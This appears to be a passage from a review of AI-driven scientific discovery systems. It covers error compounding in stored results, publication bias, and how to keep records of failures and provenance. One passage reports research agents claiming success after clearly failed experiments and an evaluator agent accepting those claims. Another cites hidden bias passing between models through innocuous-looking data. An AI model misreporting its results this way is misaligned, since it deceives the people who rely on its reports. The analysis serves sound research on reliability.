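The best evidence from a discovery task comes from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which gave systems large tables of data and asked what affects an outcome, such as whether a customer buys something. The researchers had generated the data from 351 hidden effects, so they could test each hypothesis by changing a variable and seeing what happened to the outcome. Their system, HypAgent, looks for one effect, estimates its size, subtracts it from the data and searches what is left. This keeps it from returning to a strong effect it has already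 found.

HypAgent found 51% of the hidden effects, and 47% of its distinct hypotheses were correct. Its combined score for the two was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. It still found more effects than the other systems when they could propose as many hypotheses, so its advantage did not come only from making more guesses. But more than half of its hypotheses were wrong in some respect, and subtracting a wrongly described effect distorts the data for the next search.

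More variety doesn't guarantee a better result. In Ono Filho's bin-packing experiment, it left the best method no better than before.

### When accepted errors become premises

A loop that stores its results, as Danus does, can build later candidates on earlier mistakes. Suppose each new result combines two from the previous generation, the filter checks only the new step, and 5% of the steps it accepts contain an error. A second-generation result is sound only if its own step and both earlier results are sound, which has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. By the fifth generation, each result depends on 31 steps.

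| Generation | Steps behind each result | Sound if 5% of steps are wrong | Sound if 0.5% are wrong | Sound if 5% are wrong, with rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 15 | 46% | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 31 | 20% | 86% | 98% |

The filter is equally accurate in every generation, but the share of sound results falls from 95% to 20%. Cutting the error rate tenfold slows the decline. In the last column, before anything builds on the results, a recheck removes 80% of the unsound ones and none of the sound ones. The share of sound results then stays at about 98%, even though the original filter is no better. This works only if the recheck can catch errors the filter missed.

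The example assumes that errors are independent and that results never share a premise. In a real store, many results rest on the same few entries. Each result then depends on fewer separate steps, but one bad entry can undermine a large part of the store. A result with a false premise may still be true by luck, although its stored argument doesn't establish it.

Errors can also change the generator itself if they enter its training data. *Generating on Generated* (2025) explains how an image model that trains on a random selection of its own images accumulates their flaws over successive rounds. The paper proposes keeping only images that score well on automated measures of accuracy, beauty and human preference. This filter removes flawed images, but if the measures favour typical images, it will also remove good unusual ones and make the next generator's output less varied.

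Some biases may pass through any filter that inspects one example at a time. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model picked up another's tendency by training only on number sequences the other had generated. No individual sequence revealed the tendency, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject any of them.

### Publication bias as an input

Most AI research systems draw first on the scientific literature, which people have already filtered. Positive results reach print more often than failures, a tendency called publication bias. In one study of social-science experiments, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to appear in print than null results. A model trained on this literature has few examples of failure to learn from, which may help explain the shortage of null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found.

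Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the distortion with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92%. About 36% of 100 studies gave the same result when other researchers repeated them, so the gap is 56 percentage points. The estimated gaps are 60 points in drug discovery and 35 in cancer biology. Chauhan treats all three estimates as rough, and a failed repeat doesn't always mean the original hypothesis was false.

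Chauhan then argues that AI systems widen the gap in three steps. They retrieve supporting papers more readily than contrary ones, summarise mixed evidence too positively, and give high scores to confident claims. Multiplying a factor for each step (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) gives an amplification of about 2.18. Chauhan chose these factors after reading related studies and did not measure them in a working system, so the calculation only illustrates how small biases could combine. The definition also requires each factor to be at least 1, so the product cannot represent a system that reduces the bias.

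The paper describes four ways in which the process could go wrong.

| Failure | What would happen | Evidence Chauhan offers |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rediscovery | A system proposes an idea that experiments have already contradicted | A hypothetical example about self-control research |
| Ghost evidence accumulation | Systems that read the same biased papers cite one another as independent support | 100 invented references in 51 accepted conference papers |
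| Replication laundering | An AI-generated claim returns as confirmation of itself, without a new experiment | No direct case |
| Confidence miscalibration | A system is highly confident in claims that few or no experiments have confirmed | 6,510 AI reports on 217 retracted or suspect papers, none of which mentioned the problem |

Replication laundering could begin with one system suggesting, without testing it, that a compound slows a disease. A second system cites the suggestion as earlier evidence and reaches the same conclusion. A third finds two papers that agree and reports the effect as confirmed, although nobody has tested the compound in patients or mice. Chauhan acknowledges that the case for this failure is "supported structurally rather than directly".

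The evidence for the other failures is also incomplete. Invented references show that AI errors can enter the literature, but not that several systems have built a false consensus on them. The reports on retracted papers show that a model missed serious warnings, but not that a research system then chose the wrong experiment. Publication bias and careless AI summaries are well documented, but the self-reinforcing loop between them is still a prediction.

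### Good candidates stored as failures

A memory of past results can also exclude a good idea. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) considers a loop in which a computer simulation gives a candidate a low score and the system stores the score as a failure. A language model that repeatedly reads this record then avoids the candidate and perhaps others like it. The record makes the candidate look as if it failed a laboratory test, although nobody has run one.

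This error is harder to discover than a false acceptance, because nobody tries a compound that the store lists as useless. Ding argues that such systems could behave this way, but the paper doesn't report an experiment that measures the effect.

Even a real experiment may not refute a candidate. Ding gives the example of an antibody that shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, the cells may have produced too little of it, or it may have folded badly. Later measurements can distinguish between these explanations if the laboratory has kept the details of the experiment.

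Failed experiments are worth recording. Ding, like Bisht and colleagues, cites a 2016 study of how to make new crystalline materials, in which a model learned from old laboratory records that included failed reactions. The conditions it recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the failures, because the model may have had other advantages over the chemists. But unlike low simulation scores, the failures were results of physical reactions.

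### Keeping a usable record

A store can avoid confusing these cases by recording why it has no positive result for a candidate:

- nobody has evaluated it
- a simulation or a judge gave it a low score
- an experiment failed for a reason that may have nothing to do with the idea
- a sound experiment contradicted it

Only the last is a refutation, and it holds only under the conditions of the experiment. Ding would leave most simulation scores out of permanent memory, since a better simulation can recalculate them later. The exceptions are scores that influenced a decision, which should be kept with the version of the program that produced them.

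Each accepted claim also needs a record of where it came from and which other entries it relies on. A system can then count experiments instead of citations, so that ten papers based on one experiment count once and a laundered claim counts as having no experimental support. It can also use these records to revoke the entries that depend on a wrong one, as Danus does, and to identify the entries that most of the store depends on, so that they can be rechecked first.

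The record has to come from the original data. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents reported success after experiments that had clearly failed, and that the evaluating agent often accepted these reports because it read them instead of the raw logs. Chauhan also proposes that systems disclose which sources they used and whether their own reports can appear in their later search results. In an example disclosure, the system excludes generated reports from its search results until a person has audited them.

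Bisht and colleagues propose a public repository in which AI systems would have to register each hypothesis before any simulation or test. The repository would record ideas that failed or that nobody finished testing, and make selective reporting easier to spot. It would work only if laboratories agreed to use it, and a company might not want to reveal its plans.

Some rejected candidates also need another test, but choosing them at random can be inefficient. Suppose a simulation scores 1,000 compounds, of which 50 are good, and rejects 855 bad ones and 10 good ones. A laboratory that tested 50 of the 865 rejected compounds at random would expect to find fewer than one of the 10 good ones.

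A second simulation could narrow the search for good compounds among the 865 that the first rejected. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would pass about 94 of them, and testing those would recover 8 of the 10 good ones. But if both simulations simplified the physics in the same way, the second would reject many of the same good compounds. Only random tests of rejected compounds would reveal this.
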